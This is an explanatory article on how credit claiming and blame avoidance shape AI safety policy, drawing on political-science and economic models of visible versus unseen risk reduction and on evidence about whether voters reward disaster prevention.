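# Credit claiming and blame avoidance in AI safety policy

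## What are credit claiming and blame avoidance?

Credit claiming and blame avoidance are two ways in which politicians, officials and companies manage their reputations. Claiming credit means acting or speaking so that an audience holds you personally responsible for something it likes. Avoiding blame means choosing policies, procedures or words so that nobody holds you responsible for a loss. Political scientists developed both ideas by studying legislators and ministers. The ideas matter for AI safety because much useful safety work has no visible result when it succeeds.

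In September 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other senior US officials brought industry leaders to the White House to announce voluntary AI safety commitments from eight companies. In its fact sheet, the White House (2023) named all eight, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and noted that seven leading AI companies had already made similar commitments. Anyone could see which companies had made the commitments and which administration had obtained them.

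Now imagine that an AI company spends the same week hardening the storage of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever steals the weights has the model. Engineers cut the number of staff who can copy the files, move them to machines with no direct route to the internet, and set an alarm on large transfers. The company keeps the details to itself, since thieves would like to read them too. If the work succeeds, the result is a theft that does not happen, which from outside looks exactly like a week in which nobody tried. (Some developers give their weights away on purpose. Microsoft (2026) describes such open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure.)

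The pledge is a visible measure, meaning one that outsiders can easily observe. The better locks are an example of unseen risk reduction, which is a real fall in the chance or size of harm that outsiders cannot observe directly. The pledge brought its makers public credit on the day, which the locks would not have done. It may still have been useful, since a company that has promised something at the White House may find it harder to back out later.

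### Credit claiming and position taking

The usual starting point is David Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a study of what members of the US Congress do to win re-election. Mayhew sorted these efforts into three activities. Advertising spreads a member's name through messages with little or no issue content, such as newsletters and letters of condolence. Credit claiming tries to persuade people that the member personally got the government to do something they wanted. Position taking means publicly stating a view that an audience likes. Mayhew writes that "the position itself is the political commodity," so it can win support even if nothing follows from it.

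A visible benefit earns a member of Congress credit only if voters believe that this member, out of 535, made it happen. Members therefore look for what Mayhew called particularised benefits. These go to a person, group or district small enough for one member to be their plausible source, and they seem to be given out case by case, with the member helping to decide who gets them. Examples include tracing a pensioner's missing cheque and securing a dam for the district. A member may well get credit even for a dam he had nothing to do with building, because voters expect members to bring home dams.

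Credit claiming is unconvincing on large matters. Hardly anyone will believe a member of Congress who claims responsibility for a bill to curb inflation, and voters are sensible to doubt the claim, partly because many other members supported the bill and partly because they can't easily check. One House member in Mayhew's evidence found that audiences at home noticed that an act might help people but not that he had sponsored it, so he stopped mentioning his role and stressed his support for the act.

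Most AI safety policy is a large matter in this sense. Lowering the chance of catastrophe helps everyone and takes many people's work, and voters cannot tell who contributed what. If Mayhew was right, a legislator gains more from taking a firm public stand on AI than from spending three weeks fixing the definitions in a bill.

The exception is that small expert audiences can reward work that the public never notices, and this may turn out to be the more useful half of the theory. In the 1960s the postal unions cared enough about the Post Office committees' work to watch it closely, and they repaid helpful committee members with money and volunteers.

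Newer evidence is more favorable to credit claimers than the theory's reputation would suggest. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that legislators who claim credit more often are more effective, and that survey respondents believe the claims and respond well to them. But few of the claims reach the public. Mayhew thought the electoral effect of such benefits was extraordinarily hard to measure, and suspected that members act on lore.

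### Why blame may count for more

R. Kent Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular actions more than they want to claim credit. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, which makes them react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose a policy takes $50 from each voter in one group and gives $50 to each voter in another group of the same size. Because of the bias, the politician loses more support from the first group than they gain from the second.

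Weaver's strategies follow from that sum. Agenda limitation keeps a politically damaging choice from coming up, as when a committee chair avoids a vote on AI licensing by never scheduling a hearing. Passing the buck gives the choice to somebody else, as when a legislature orders an agency to set "reasonable" safety thresholds and leaves it to handle the complaints. Scapegoating comes after the damage, as when a minister blames a contractor or the previous government. A politician who jumps on the bandwagon drops an unpopular position for the one about to win, like an opponent of a ban who votes for it once it is sure to pass.

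Weaver also predicted that politicians would give up discretion even when it offers them good chances to claim credit. For example, a legislature that makes pensions rise automatically with prices can no longer announce an increase each year, but it also avoids the risk of having to refuse one.

*Information Valence and Evaluations of Congress and Individual Legislators* (Munis and Ashton, 2018) tested the bias in six survey experiments with 2,242 people recruited online. Respondents read about a fictional legislator, or about Congress, getting better or worse over several years. They needed less bad news to conclude that things had got worse than good news to conclude that things had improved, and they were quicker to punish than to reward. Party loyalty altered the size of the gap in most of the studies, though the draft is inconsistent about the direction of that effect. It also cites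 older work on US presidential elections which found that short economic downturns reduced the incumbent party's vote, while upturns had no discernible effect.

Other findings are less clear-cut. *Praise many, blame fewer*, by Schein, Jackson and colleagues, cites one experiment in which people judged blame more extremely than praise, and another in which they held the winners of high-profile chess games more responsible for the result than the losers. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, discusses findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare entitlements, which should be close to an ideal case for Weaver's theory. Politicians might still fear a punishment that rarely comes, or they might escape it because they are good at avoiding blame. Election results alone can't easily show which explanation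 is right. *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, warns that analysts often invoke both motives but poorly understand their components.

### Presentation, delegation and policy choice

Christopher Hood, an Oxford scholar of government, has done much of the work of classifying these tactics. *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, defines blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility. Blame requires both, so an official can try to avoid it by arguing that nothing bad happened or that someone else was responsible.

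*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) describes three general strategies for avoiding blame. Presentational strategies use spin, excuses and justifications to influence what people think. Agency strategies limit formal responsibility, usually by delegating it. Policy strategies involve choosing rules and procedures that remove discretion or attract the least criticism. An AI company could use all three by issuing a reassuring statement after an incident, having an outside firm sign off its tests, and adopting a fixed checklist that every manager can later show they followed.

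Officials can make excuses after a failure, but delegation and protective procedures only help if they are set up beforehand. So the fear of blame can shape safety rules years before anything goes wrong, when nobody is looking for its influence.

It is unclear whether these strategies protect officials from blame. The 2007 study followed two British exam scandals day by day. In Scotland in 2000, some 16,748 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, examiners had to raise the overall grades of 1,945 candidates. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility for it. The results cast doubt on how well presentation works and on whether delegation shields ministers from criticism over operational failures. The later comparison covered 106 responses by four heads of government to personal scandals, and only personal statements had a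 systematic effect on the next day's blame. Officials who give up useful discretion to avoid blame may therefore gain no protection by doing so.

Motive is also hard to prove. Boerbaitz points out in *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's book of the same name, that a director who hands powers to an advisory board may want to deflect blame, to run the agency better, or both. Hood argues that we sometimes don't have to choose between these explanations, because a defensive reorganisation can still improve things. Similarly, an AI company that hires an auditor only to protect itself may still get a good audit.

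### Who judges, and what they can see

Voters judge legislators mostly at a distance. They can see speeches, the names of bills and, if they look, votes, but not whether a clause lowered the chance of an accident. Journalists see more, but accidents and quarrels are the easiest for them to see. Munis and Ashton cite an analysis of major newspapers in Britain, the US and Canada in which negative stories outnumbered positive ones two to one. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, writes that politicians favour attacks on opponents because people pay more attention to negative messages, and that the usual result is stalemate.

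Regulators answer to ministers, legislators and courts. Ministers follow their work through briefings and headlines, while courts review the cases people bring, often after the harm, and rely on documents to do so. A regulator with a complete file is therefore in a better position than one who made a good decision but wrote little down.

AI companies, especially the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, are judged by the most varied groups of people. Customers see the product's answers, refusals and price. Investors see revenue and whatever risks the company discloses. Outsiders can also read the developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results, but they can't tell from it whether the developer follows those rules. A third-party audit, in which an independent body checks the company's safety claims,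 can help them find out.

A company's staff see the most, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a stranger might log in to the system that stores a model's weights but copy nothing. A company that reports a near miss invites blame for something nobody else would have noticed. A safe harbour makes reporting less risky. It is a legal promise of reduced or no penalty for those who disclose a problem under set conditions.

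Government evaluators are somewhere in between. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement that lets the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of models before their public release. But the public cannot see what the evaluators do. The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that in early August 2026 the Trump administration finalised its voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", roughly those that match or exceed today's most advanced, and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that large developers had reviewed the text with officials. Representative Lori Trahan objected that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned."

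Publishing more is an imperfect remedy. *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (Hood, 2007) argues that officials who fear blame can weaken transparency rules or even turn them against their purpose. Someone who expects strangers to read the minutes of a meeting may stop writing candid ones.

### Visibility and risk reduction

How easily people can see a measure and how much risk it removes are separate questions, and everyday life supplies every combination.

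| | Reduces the risk a lot | Reduces the risk little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can easily see it** | Seat belts in a car | A "wet floor" sign that stands all year on a dry floor |
| **Outsiders cannot see it** | Fire-resistant seals around the pipes inside the walls of a block of flats | A risk-assessment form that staff fill in, file and never read |

The wet-floor sign is a symbolic measure, meaning it is visible but has little or no effect on the risk it addresses. Hidden work can be worthless too, as the filed form is, so a company that says "trust us, the real safety work is internal" has not yet shown that this work is effective.

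Real measures are harder to sort into the columns than floor signs are. Sorting them requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe directly. It also requires checking for substitution, where harm shifts to a route the measure does not cover. For example, a guard at the door of a data centre does little if a thief can copy a model's weights through an employee's laptop.

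The common complaint about AI safety policy combines two claims. The first is that the wish for credit and the fear of blame lead legislators, regulators and companies to favour visible measures over unseen risk reduction. The second is that the measures they favour reduce little risk. Either claim could be true without the other. Officials might seek visibility and still choose effective measures, such as requiring seat belts, or they might choose weak measures for other reasons, such as ignorance, cost or industry pressure. Formal models and evidence on whether voters reward prevention bear mainly on the first claim. Testing the second requires a comparison with what the same money and effort would have achieved elsewhere.

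Blame makes the first claim less obvious than it sounds. The theft of a leading model's weights would be major news, and everyone would know which company had lost them. An executive who thinks such a theft is likely, and expects to still be in the job when it becomes public, has a selfish reason to pay for security that will never earn any credit. That reason is much weaker for an executive who expects to have left by then, or who thinks a security certification will be enough of a defence against blame.

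## Why would an official prefer measures people can see?

Economists have a general explanation of why people who earn rewards for one kind of work neglect another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their main examples is teachers' pay. Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (One teacher in South Carolina went further, and passed answers to the statewide tests to her geography classes.)

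The problem comes from limited attention. An hour of drill is an hour less for discussion, so a reward for test scores works like a tax on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how large the reward should be when nobody can measure the other task at all. In slightly simplified notation, their answer is:

best reward for the measured task = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + R)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and s is the number of hours of unmeasured work a teacher drops for each extra hour of measured work. R grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay. In an invented example, B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8, and each hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion. The top of the fraction is then 6, and a bonus makes sense. If B₂ is instead 12 and each hour of drill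 displaces a full hour of discussion, the top is −2. The school should then, if anything, discourage drilling, even though drilling is useful and even if the test is perfectly accurate.

The same reasoning explains why homeowners rarely write a bonus for finishing on time into a renovation contract, although delays are common and miserable, while commercial clients often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a homeowner can't measure care over detail or helpful advice, and a builder chasing a deadline bonus would skimp on both. Commercial clients can specify the quality they want and check that they got it. A flat fee works for the homeowner only because builders do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and if nobody did, a builder on a flat fee would do no work.

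An elected official is in the same position as the teacher, but the reward is votes instead of a bonus. Better measurement is one remedy in the theory. An employer can also weaken the reward for the measured task, or split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone whose pay depends less on results. Millions of voters can hardly agree to care less about what they see, but a legislature can split the work by giving the hidden part to a body whose staff never stand for election.

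All this leaves open why sensible voters, who could presumably work it out for themselves, would go on rewarding the visible part.

### Suspicion of hidden spending

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, explains this preference without assuming that anyone is foolish. The model has three players: voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can pay for measures that voters observe, each aimed at one type of attack, or for general measures that voters cannot observe. Airport passenger screening is an observable measure, while running informants inside a terrorist group is a hidden one. The government can also use money for its own ends, which economists call rent-seeking and which could include theft or jobs for allies.

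The problem arises because the government values rents or cares less about terrorism than voters do. If voters fund covert work and no attack follows, they can't tell whether the informants did their job or even existed. They can at least see the screeners that airport security money pays for. Voters therefore have good reason to base their support on observable measures, and a government that wants to stay in office spends more on those measures than is best for society. Bueno de Mesquita finds this distortion especially severe when the government puts great weight on rents.

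A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. A government has a budget of 10 to split between visible measures, v, and hidden measures, h. With no spending at all, the expected harm is 1. With spending, the remaining harm is

1 / [(1 + v/5)(1 + h)]

so a unit of hidden spending does more than a unit of visible spending, though each kind does less as more money goes into it. If the government spends all the hidden money honestly, the best split is v = 3 and h = 7, which brings the harm down to 0.078. Now suppose the government diverts 80% of the hidden money. Each hidden unit then does only a fifth of the work, 0.2h replaces h in the formula, and the best split becomes v = 5 and h = 5, with a harm of 0.25.

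| Split of the budget | Harm if all hidden money reaches its purpose | Harm if the government diverts 80% of hidden money |
|---|---|---|
| All visible (v = 10, h = 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Even (v = 5, h = 5) | 0.083 | **0.250** |
| Mostly hidden (v = 3, h = 7) | **0.078** | 0.260 |
| All hidden (v = 0, h = 10) | 0.091 | 0.333 |

Voters who expect diversion are therefore right to ask for more visible spending than an honest expert would recommend, but only strong suspicion justifies asking for much more. Voters who think half the hidden money is diverted should want v = 3.5, which is close to the expert's recommendation. Voters should want the whole budget spent visibly only if they think about 93% or more of the hidden money is diverted.

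In the table, harm rises only from 0.078 to 0.083 when voters wrongly suspect an honest government and force it into the even split. Actual diversion more than triples the harm. In this example at least, a citizen concerned about safety should worry much more about diversion than about the bias towards visible measures. A different formula could reverse that, and nobody knows the right formula for AI. In AI, diversion might mean that a company announces a large safety budget, then lets the safety team's computers gradually be moved to product work.

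Terrorists can also change their plans, and this substitution makes visible measures less effective than they look. When a measure blocks one route, some attackers give up and others switch to a different route. The measure's net benefit is the harm it prevents on the blocked route minus the harm it shifts elsewhere.

Suppose terrorists plan 100 attacks, 60 on aircraft and 40 on other targets, and screening stops all 60 attacks on aircraft. If 40 of the thwarted attackers attack trains instead, screening has prevented only 20 attacks, but a minister could truthfully announce that attacks on aircraft had fallen from 60 to zero. Total deaths could even rise if attacks on trains kill more people than attacks on aircraft. Aviation provides some evidence of how often real attackers switch targets.

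An informant inside a terrorist group threatens its plans whichever target it picks, so general measures lose less to substitution. Bueno de Mesquita finds that overspending on observable measures is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, because each observable measure then covers a smaller share of what they might do. In the toy example, if substitution halves the value of every visible unit, so that v/10 replaces v/5, an honest government's best split becomes v = 0.5 and h = 9.5. Voters who fear diversion and forget about substitution will still ask for v = 5.

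Substitution matters most when an attacker can choose another route. A thief who wants a company's model weights will look for an unguarded copy. But if a software fault makes a model give dangerous medical advice, a fix that covers only that fault can still work, because nobody is trying to get around it.

Bueno de Mesquita's model assumes that visible measures are narrow and hidden ones are general, which is its weakest assumption when applied to AI. Real measures often don't fit this pairing. A public licensing regime for frontier developers would be visible and could cover many kinds of harm, while a secret patch for one security hole is hidden and narrow. Where the pairing fails, voters may still favour visible measures out of suspicion, but substitution gives them less reason to regret that choice.

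Bueno de Mesquita's suggested remedy is also unexpected. Voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for example by asking less of it on matters other than security. A government that values re-election more has more reason to keep its voters satisfied. But the voters get worse roads and schools, so the trade may not be worthwhile for them.

### Rare disasters and quiet years

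An honest government could neglect hidden work too, if the disaster is rare enough. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who wants to keep the job and a principal, such as an electorate, who decides whether to keep them on. The principal can't observe the policymaker's ability or actions, and can only guess how able the policymaker is from how things turned out.

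When a crisis could be catastrophic, the principal would be better off if the policymaker took preventive action. But if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker instead works on things that benefit the principal when no crisis comes, because that is most probably the situation in which the principal will judge the policymaker.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and a preventive measure would halve that chance. Over a four-year term, an official who does nothing has a 92% chance of seeing no disaster, and an official who adopts the measure has a 96% chance. If officials win re-election half the time after a quiet term and never after a disaster, the measure raises the official's overall chance of re-election from 46% to 48%. A popular road scheme that raised the chance of winning after a quiet term from 50% to 55% would bring the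 overall figure to 51% without the preventive measure. The road scheme helps the official's career more, however many people the disaster would kill, because the official would lose only one election whatever the death toll.

Voters would need a lot of patience to notice that the measure was working and perhaps reward it. Suppose they know that the original risk was 2% a year and initially think the measure is equally likely to halve that risk or do nothing. A quiet year has a probability of 99% if the measure works and 98% if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence) each quiet year multiplies the odds that it works by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

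After four quiet years, the voters' belief that the measure works has risen from 50% to 51%. They would need about 216 quiet years to reach 90%, so the official who brought in the measure would not live to get credit for it.

By contrast, voters learn a lot from a single disaster. A disaster is twice as likely if the measure does nothing, so one disaster cuts their belief that the measure works from 50% to 33%, and they would then need about 68 quiet years to return to 50%. These voters have no negativity bias, because they weigh good and bad news exactly as the evidence warrants, but they still give almost no credit for quiet years and a good deal of blame for a disaster.

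This is mostly due to rarity. If the measure either cut the yearly risk of a common hazard from 40% to 20% or did nothing, four years without an incident would raise voters' belief that it worked to 76%, and eight would raise it above 90%. An official who reduces the number of burst water mains can therefore hope for thanks within two terms.

Voters who don't know the true risk have an even harder time, because quiet years then count as evidence that there was little danger to begin with. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue that when people understand the risk of a disaster poorly, good experiences can lead them to underestimate it and invest too little in prevention. A successful measure could therefore lose support, as each quiet year makes it look less necessary. Benoît and Dubra also argue that elected officials have an incentive to underinvest, especially against relatively unlikely disasters,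 and that back-up systems can make people careless because they can count on another safeguard to catch their mistakes.

Wiener (2016) starts from the same difficulty and argues that the inability to learn from experience is the best reason to act in advance against rare catastrophes, better than uncertainty itself. Wiener also suggests that experts will worry about such risks more than the public does, whereas the public tends to worry more about familiar, vivid dangers. If so, an official who listens to the experts will be spending on something that most voters don't yet fear. But Wiener warns that misplaced precaution can create catastrophic risks of its own, so it matters whether the experts are right about which disaster to prepare for.

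Officials also neglect policies with slow benefits. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, model voters who can observe neither a politician's ability nor their policy choices. Incumbents spend too little on costly policies that bring benefits later, because they want to look able now. More uncertainty makes them less short-sighted, probably because voters learn less about a politician's ability from good results when luck plays a large part. Incumbents then gain less by sacrificing the future to produce good results now.

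Fox and Van Weelden's model depends heavily on the assumption that nobody sees what the policymaker does. Governments publish budgets, and auditors, journalists and unions read them, so preventive action is often partly visible even when its effects are not. The model also relies on the assumption that the policymaker wants to keep the job. An official who fears the deaths themselves, or a prison sentence for negligence, has another reason to act, which the model leaves out.

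### When visible prevention looks suspicious

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that officials can underspend on prevention even when voters can see what they spend. Its model is about elections and spending on measures against natural disasters and climate change. These measures cost money at once and bring benefits over many years. Politicians in the model know things about their own motives that voters don't. In the outcome the paper describes, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

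The result sounds perverse, but it is possible because voters can't see politicians' motives. A politician who spends unusually large amounts may be far-sighted, or may be favoring friends in the construction business, and voters have to judge which is more likely.

The following example, whose numbers do not come from Gailmard and Patty, shows one way suspicion could produce such a result. Suppose one politician in five profits privately from flood-defence contracts and always proposes a large scheme, while honest politicians propose one only a tenth of the time. A voter who sees a large scheme should then think there is a 71% chance that its sponsor is corrupt. Honest politicians respond by proposing fewer large schemes, which makes the remaining ones look more suspicious. Eventually only corrupt politicians propose them, and voters are right to punish anyone who does. Honest candidates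 then campaign on other issues, even if everyone knows the town needs a higher wall.

The argument is weak because it depends heavily on what voters expect. In the illustration, if honest politicians proposed large schemes nine times out of ten, a voter who saw one would put the chance of a crooked sponsor at only 22%, close to the 20% they would assume about any politician. The same town could settle into either habit. A model of this kind can explain why a bad habit lasts, but it is less useful for explaining how likely people were to fall into it. It is also less convincing where the spender has no obvious way to profit from the spending.

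In *To Act or not to Act?*, Fishman and Klunover (2020) also let voters see the preventive measure, but voters may never learn whether it was needed. An incumbent faces a possible disaster and can pay to prevent it. A competent incumbent knows the true probability of disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. If the incumbent does nothing, everyone soon finds out whether that was a mistake. If the incumbent acts, there is some probability, y, that nobody ever discovers whether the disaster would have happened. In their example, a floodgate that holds back all the water may leave no evidence that there was a flood, while one that lets a harmless trickle through shows that it stopped a flood.

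Suppose voters look back and ask only whether the choice seems right on what they now know. An incumbent who does nothing loses office if the disaster comes. An incumbent who acts loses office if it turns out that no disaster was coming. If nobody ever finds out, voters give the incumbent who acted the benefit of the doubt. Weighing the two dangers, a competent incumbent acts when the true probability of disaster is above

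(1 − y) / (2 − y)

If voters always learn the truth (y = 0), the incumbent acts only when the disaster is more likely than not. If they learn it half the time, the incumbent acts when the probability of disaster exceeds one third. If they never learn it, the incumbent acts against almost any risk, because nobody can show that the measure was unnecessary.

This is nearly the reverse of the result for hidden work, in which Fox and Van Weelden's policymaker neglects a rare danger because nobody sees the effort. Fishman and Klunover's incumbent may take a precaution against a trivial danger, since everybody sees the effort and nobody can prove it pointless. Taken together, the two results imply that we should expect officials to overdo a measure when it is conspicuous and nobody can check whether it is needed. Much of AI safety policy meets both conditions. If a state requires a warning label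 on chatbots and no chatbot causes a disaster there, hardly anyone will be able to show that the label was useless.

The formula also implies that giving voters more information can make an incumbent's decisions worse for them. Voters in the model want action whenever the probability of disaster is above its average, because Fishman and Klunover set the cost of acting equal to that average. If the average is 2%, an incumbent whose voters always learn the truth would do nothing about a 49% chance of disaster, for fear of looking foolish afterwards, while one whose voters never learn it would spend heavily against a chance of one in a thousand. The incumbent's threshold matches the voters' only if the truth stays hidden about 98% of the time.

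Fishman and Klunover also consider voters who ask what a choice reveals about the incumbent's competence. An incompetent incumbent has no special information about the risk, and so makes the same choice whatever the true risk is. If competent incumbents sometimes choose differently, that usual choice suggests incompetence, and every incumbent wants to avoid it. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts or that none does, so competent incumbents don't use what they know. In the basic version of the model, this leaves voters worse off than if they had judged incumbents only by results.

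That finding assumes that voters reason about competence in an odd way, judging it from the incumbent's choice alone and ignoring what happens next. An incumbent who builds a floodgate just before water trickles through it has given some evidence of knowledge. If voters counted that evidence, competent incumbents might be free to use what they know.

### What better observation could fix

In each of these models, bad policy can arise even if voters are not foolish. Scholars have often taken elections as evidence that voters judge poorly. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who concluded from the effects of outside shocks on elections that voters' capacity for sensible judgements about credit and blame is "highly circumscribed." The article argues that such shocks would affect elections even if voters were rational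 and never blamed an incumbent for events outside the incumbent's control, because a shock changes what voters can learn. A flood, for instance, shows them whether the emergency services work.

If voters are reasoning well from poor information, it makes more sense to improve the information than to lecture them about their biases, which would achieve little. For hidden work, better information would address the cause of the problem. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters overvalue visible measures because they can't observe the general ones, and in Fox and Van Weelden's, the policymaker neglects prevention because nobody can observe it. Publishing the details of covert work would ruin it, so someone voters trust would have to inspect it for them. In the toy budget, an auditor who stopped all the diversion would let voters accept the mostly hidden split, and harm would fall from 0.25 to 0.078.

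Near misses could help observers judge a safety measure in years without a disaster. Suppose the measure that may or may not halve a 2% yearly risk of disaster would, if it works, also halve a 40% yearly chance of some near miss that observers can record. Four years without a near miss would then raise their confidence that the measure works to about 76%, compared with 51% if they knew only that there had been no disasters. The observers need some assurance that the company or agency is reporting its near misses, because otherwise a lack of reports could mean that near misses happened and went unreported.

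Better observation is a less obvious remedy for the problem that Gailmard and Patty describe, because voters there can't see the politician's motive. Publishing a larger total for flood defences would only make them more suspicious, though checking who gets the contracts might reassure them. In Fishman and Klunover's model, voters can already see the measure and later learn with certainty whether it was needed. When they judge officials by that hindsight, officials become too reluctant to act against rare disasters. An observer who could tell voters how the risk looked when the official made the decision would help more than one who could only report how it turned out.

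The models are also useful only to the extent that the behaviour they explain is real. Gailmard and Patty, like Fishman and Klunover, cite earlier findings about elections and disasters that fit their results. But *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, and election results suggesting that voters act on those views. If that is right, some officials may be neglecting prevention to please voters who would support spending on it.

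## Do voters reward prevention?

American governments spend money both on preparing for natural disasters and on helping people afterwards, so election results can show which kind of spending voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared the two across US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that relief spending won votes for the president's party, but they detected no such effect from preparedness spending.

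Most of the relief was direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about sixteen dollars to one. The imbalance also grew, from 28 cents of preparedness spending for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Without a programme of grants to fire departments that was mostly about terrorism, the 2004 figure was about 1 cent.

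### What the county results show

A county that gets a lot of disaster money may differ from its neighbours in many other ways that affect how it votes. Healy and Malhotra dealt with this partly through county fixed effects, which in effect compare each county only with itself at other elections. Year fixed effects then remove anything that moved the whole country at once, such as a recession. They also allowed for the damage that disasters had done and for the incumbent party's previous vote in the county. Their basic result, with those other terms left out, is

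incumbent party's vote share (%) = 0.347 × relief − 0.11 × preparedness + …

Here "relief" and "preparedness" are each the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the election. The relief estimate is three times its standard error (0.116), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The preparedness estimate is close to its standard error (0.087), so the true value could easily be zero.

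On these figures, raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person is associated with a gain of about 0.6 percentage points in the incumbent party's share of the county vote. The same rise in preparedness spending is associated with a change between a loss of 0.5 points and a gain of 0.1. This range rules out a reward for preparedness anywhere near as large as the one for relief. In a fuller version of the analysis, the coefficient for relief rises to 0.454, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote.

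However, counties that had supported the president's party got more relief, by about 1.8% for each extra point of the party's previous vote share, so the money was not distributed at random. Controlling for past votes helps, but a county that was already swinging towards the president might also have been good at getting favours. The study also cannot show what individual voters knew or wanted.

*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) provides a partial test, using French municipalities whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Natural disasters reduced a mayor's chances of re-election. Prevention plans limited the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for them. Voters rewarded investment spending and debt reduction, so a prevention plan might still help a mayor indirectly by keeping the town's finances healthy after a flood.

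### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Voters' indifference would do little harm if preparedness did not work. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value by comparing the damage in each county with what the government had spent there over the previous two election cycles. The arithmetic runs as follows:

1. Disasters did an average of $47.0 billion of damage per election cycle.
2. A 1% rise in preparedness spending reduced later damage by 0.105%, which is $49.4 million.
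3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% rise cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved for each extra dollar, in a single election cycle.

A flood wall keeps working after the next election, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings. They assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that projects lose 6% of their effect each year. Together, these rates reduce the value of a saving by a factor of about 1.47 every four years. The first election cycle's $7.37 is worth $5.00 today, the next cycle's saving is worth $3.39, and the one after that $2.30. The total over all cycles is about $15.

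Healy and Malhotra warn that this is an average return and that the next dollar would probably save less. Governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. A town's first flood wall may protect the hospital, and its second a car park. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% margin of error around the 0.105 implies a saving of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in one cycle. Even the low end exceeds the dollar spent, and the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15 for the total saving.

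### Why relief might win votes

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations, and their results suggest that visibility alone doesn't explain why voters fail to reward preparedness. Projects that started and finished within a single presidential term won no votes, which counts against the idea that voters credit the wrong president when a project begins under one and finishes under another. There was also no project size above which preparedness won votes, as there might have been if voters noticed only big projects. Voters also didn't seem to care much whether the money came in the year before the election or earlier in the term.

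An effect appeared only in the test that separated relief paid to individuals from relief spent collectively. Direct payments had a large effect on votes (0.519). Collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, had no detectable effect (−0.051, well within the margin of error). Debris removal is highly visible, yet it seems to have earned the president no votes. This fits Mayhew's account of particularised benefits better than the idea that voters simply reward what they can see.

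Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether a voter would reward a president for a grant to strengthen her own roof.

### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure." In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, the political scientists Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short dispute this conclusion because the county study measured votes but not what people wanted. They asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023.

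In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government chose prevention. By 2023, with Covid out of the headlines, the share that put prevention first had fallen by about five points but was still a large majority. Before the 2021 survey had mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up unprompted when writing about disaster spending, and 33% brought up relief.

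Respondents also rated reasons for favouring one kind of spending over the other, on a scale from 0 (not a reason) to 1 (a very good reason). One reason for preferring relief was that prevention money is less visible and so easier to misspend, which is close to a suspicion that some of the rational-voter models rely on. It scored 0.52, while the highest-rated reasons for prevention scored 0.73. So the suspicion exists, but it doesn't seem strong enough to turn most people against prevention.

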